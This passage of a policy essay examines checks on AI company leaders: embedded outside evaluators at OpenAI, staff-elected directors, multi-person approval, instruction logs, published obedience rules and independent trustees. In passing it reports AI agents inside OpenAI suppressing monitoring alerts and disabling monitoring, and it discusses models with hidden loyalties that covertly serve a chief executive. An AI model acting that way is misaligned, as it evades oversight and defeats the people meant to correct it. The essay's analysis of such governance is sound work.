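OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators. Their terms vary:

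- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and that the access isn't comparable to an employee's.
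- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious evaluators, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge, and the programme's terms support this. For example, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

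Outside evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and many people blamed that arrangement for Andersen's leniency. Transluce is in a better position because it accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

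Evaluators have little power of their own. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on companies' decisions. A listed company needs a financial auditor to sign its accounts, and the auditor can refuse. No American AI company needs an evaluator's signature to release a model. If Congress required one, evaluators could block a release by withholding it, and it would matter much more who chooses and pays them.

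Until then, their influence depends on who reads their findings. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, this committee can halt the release of a model. Having both the findings and this power makes it a stronger check than having only one would. The public will see results only for released models, although the most dangerous model may be an internal one that few people know about.

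None of these assessments appears to test for the danger that Davidson and his co-authors call hidden loyalty. Apollo Research will test whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions. But a model that a chief executive had trained to serve her secretly would be doing what its developer intended, at least if she counts as the developer.

### Making more people essential

Several proposals would widen control from the inside, by requiring more people to agree before a leader can act or stay in office.

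#### Staff-elected directors

Employees could elect some of the board. If they chose one of the three Anthropic directors whom the founders now elect, Amodei would need two allies among the other five directors to keep his job, instead of one among the trust's four. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff director would probably have voted to keep Altman, and could also have told the other directors how employees would react, which they most needed to know.

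Evidence from Germany suggests that directors elected by workers don't simply raise workers' pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares German companies founded just before and just after August 1994, when new companies no longer had to give a third of their board seats to workers. The requirement had no effect on wages, and the companies still subject to it invested more. Those workers rarely owned millions of dollars in shares, though, so AI researchers might vote differently. Staff directors would also lose their value as automation shrank the workforce that elected them.

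#### Approval by several people

A company could require several people to approve any sensitive use of its models, such as turning off their safety restrictions or giving thousands of agents a secret task. If each of three approvers independently had an even chance of refusing a bad request, all three would approve it only one time in eight. But if the leader could replace anyone who refused, she would eventually find three people who agreed. The loyalty norm would be strong among approvers, because the job requires few rare skills and thousands of people could replace them. Approvers are therefore a much better check if trustees or outside directors appoint them.

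#### Logs of instructions

A permanent record of what people tell AI systems to do would help investigators and might deter a leader from giving an order she couldn't defend. The record would be useless if she or the AI agents could edit it. California's lawsuit cites an OpenAI report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The logs would therefore be safest outside the company's systems, although keeping them there would give hackers another set of secrets to steal.

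#### Published rules on whom AI systems obey

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents explaining whose instructions their models should follow. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 goes further, since it tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Publishing a rule lets evaluators test whether models follow it and makes it harder to change quietly. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and leaves room for specialised models trained differently, so a chief executive who wanted an obedient model could ask for one of those.

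#### The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies train their models not to assist with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and secure them against tampering. They also want companies to disclose what their best systems can do and how they use computing power, and to give several independent groups access to the same capabilities. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to take power.

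For selectorate theory, the proposals on sharing access matter most because they preserve other people's ability to resist. An audit helps only if somebody acts on the result, whereas a rival group with equally capable AI threatens the plotters even if nobody has audited them. Wider access also helps criminals and hostile states, so Davidson and his co-authors would share the most dangerous capabilities only with selected institutions, which someone would have to choose.

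### Would a larger coalition serve the public?

A larger coalition makes a leader spend more on benefits its members share, but outsiders may not want the same benefits, as FIFA's grants and ticket prices show. At an AI company, those benefits include a higher share price, which outsiders may not want if raising it does too much harm.

Suppose releasing a model early would raise a company's value by 10% but slightly increase everyone's risk of dying in an accident. An employee with $1.5 million in shares, OpenAI's average stock award in 2025, would gain $150,000. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, based on how much money people seem to accept for taking small risks. By that measure, the gain would compensate the employee for an added risk of death of just over 1%. Somebody with no shares would find the same risk worth taking only if the model brought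 them large benefits. Staff could therefore vote for a risk that almost everyone else would reject.

This example assumes that employees care only about themselves, and many don't. The fired researchers claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July 2026 for an industry-wide slowdown. That is about a tenth of the company's headcount at the end of 2025. But such a slowdown would hurt them less than one at OpenAI alone, because competitors couldn't take advantage of it.

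A better argument for a large coalition holds even if most of its members prefer growth. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of employees would refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, or would expose it, whatever the consequences for them. A group of ten would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 100 would have an 87% chance. A leader who could identify these people would keep them out, but that is much harder to do with 100 people than with ten. So a large coalition may protect the public more through these few members than through its votes.

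The public would gain most if people who bear the risks of AI, and don't profit from it, joined the coalition. Ordinary voters can join only through governments, which can't currently remove an AI company's leader for unsafe practices. It would be quicker to give that power to trustees who act on the public's behalf.

### Trustees with nothing to gain

Trustees who receive no private goods from a leader have none to lose if she is replaced. Setting the private share to zero in the earlier formula removes the loyalty norm, so the leader must spend all the company's resources to stay in office. This arrangement demands more of her than any other in the model. If the trustees care about the company's mission, she must serve it as well as any available rival would.

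But the model can also support the opposite conclusion. Trustees without shares don't gain from dividends or growth either. If they have no strong feelings about the mission, they are equally satisfied under any leader. In the model, indifferent supporters stay with the incumbent, so the leader would be completely safe without giving them anything. The conclusion therefore depends on how much the trustees care about the mission, and the theory doesn't explain that.

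OpenAI's outside directors, who held no equity, voted to dismiss CEO Sam Altman in 2023, showing that people without a financial stake will sometimes act. A dismissal like that would be easier to sustain if AI agents did most of the work, so automation could make a committed trust more powerful while making staff less powerful.

Trustees may also do little, because removing a chief executive means months of conflict, hostile publicity and the risk of wrecking a company worth over a trillion dollars, while a trustee who does nothing faces no penalty. Even if trustees are barred from holding shares, the chief executive can still offer them attention, inside knowledge and a sense of being close to great events. Trustees also learn about the company mostly from the chief executive, unless evaluators or staff can report to them directly.

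Someone therefore has to check the trustees. If they choose their own successors, as Anthropic said in 2023 that its trustees would, nobody outside can replace a complacent group. Attorneys general, universities or scientific academies could each appoint a trustee for a fixed term, and the trust could hire its own technical staff. These changes would bring in people who owe nothing to the company, but they would also give politicians a reason to fight over the appointments.
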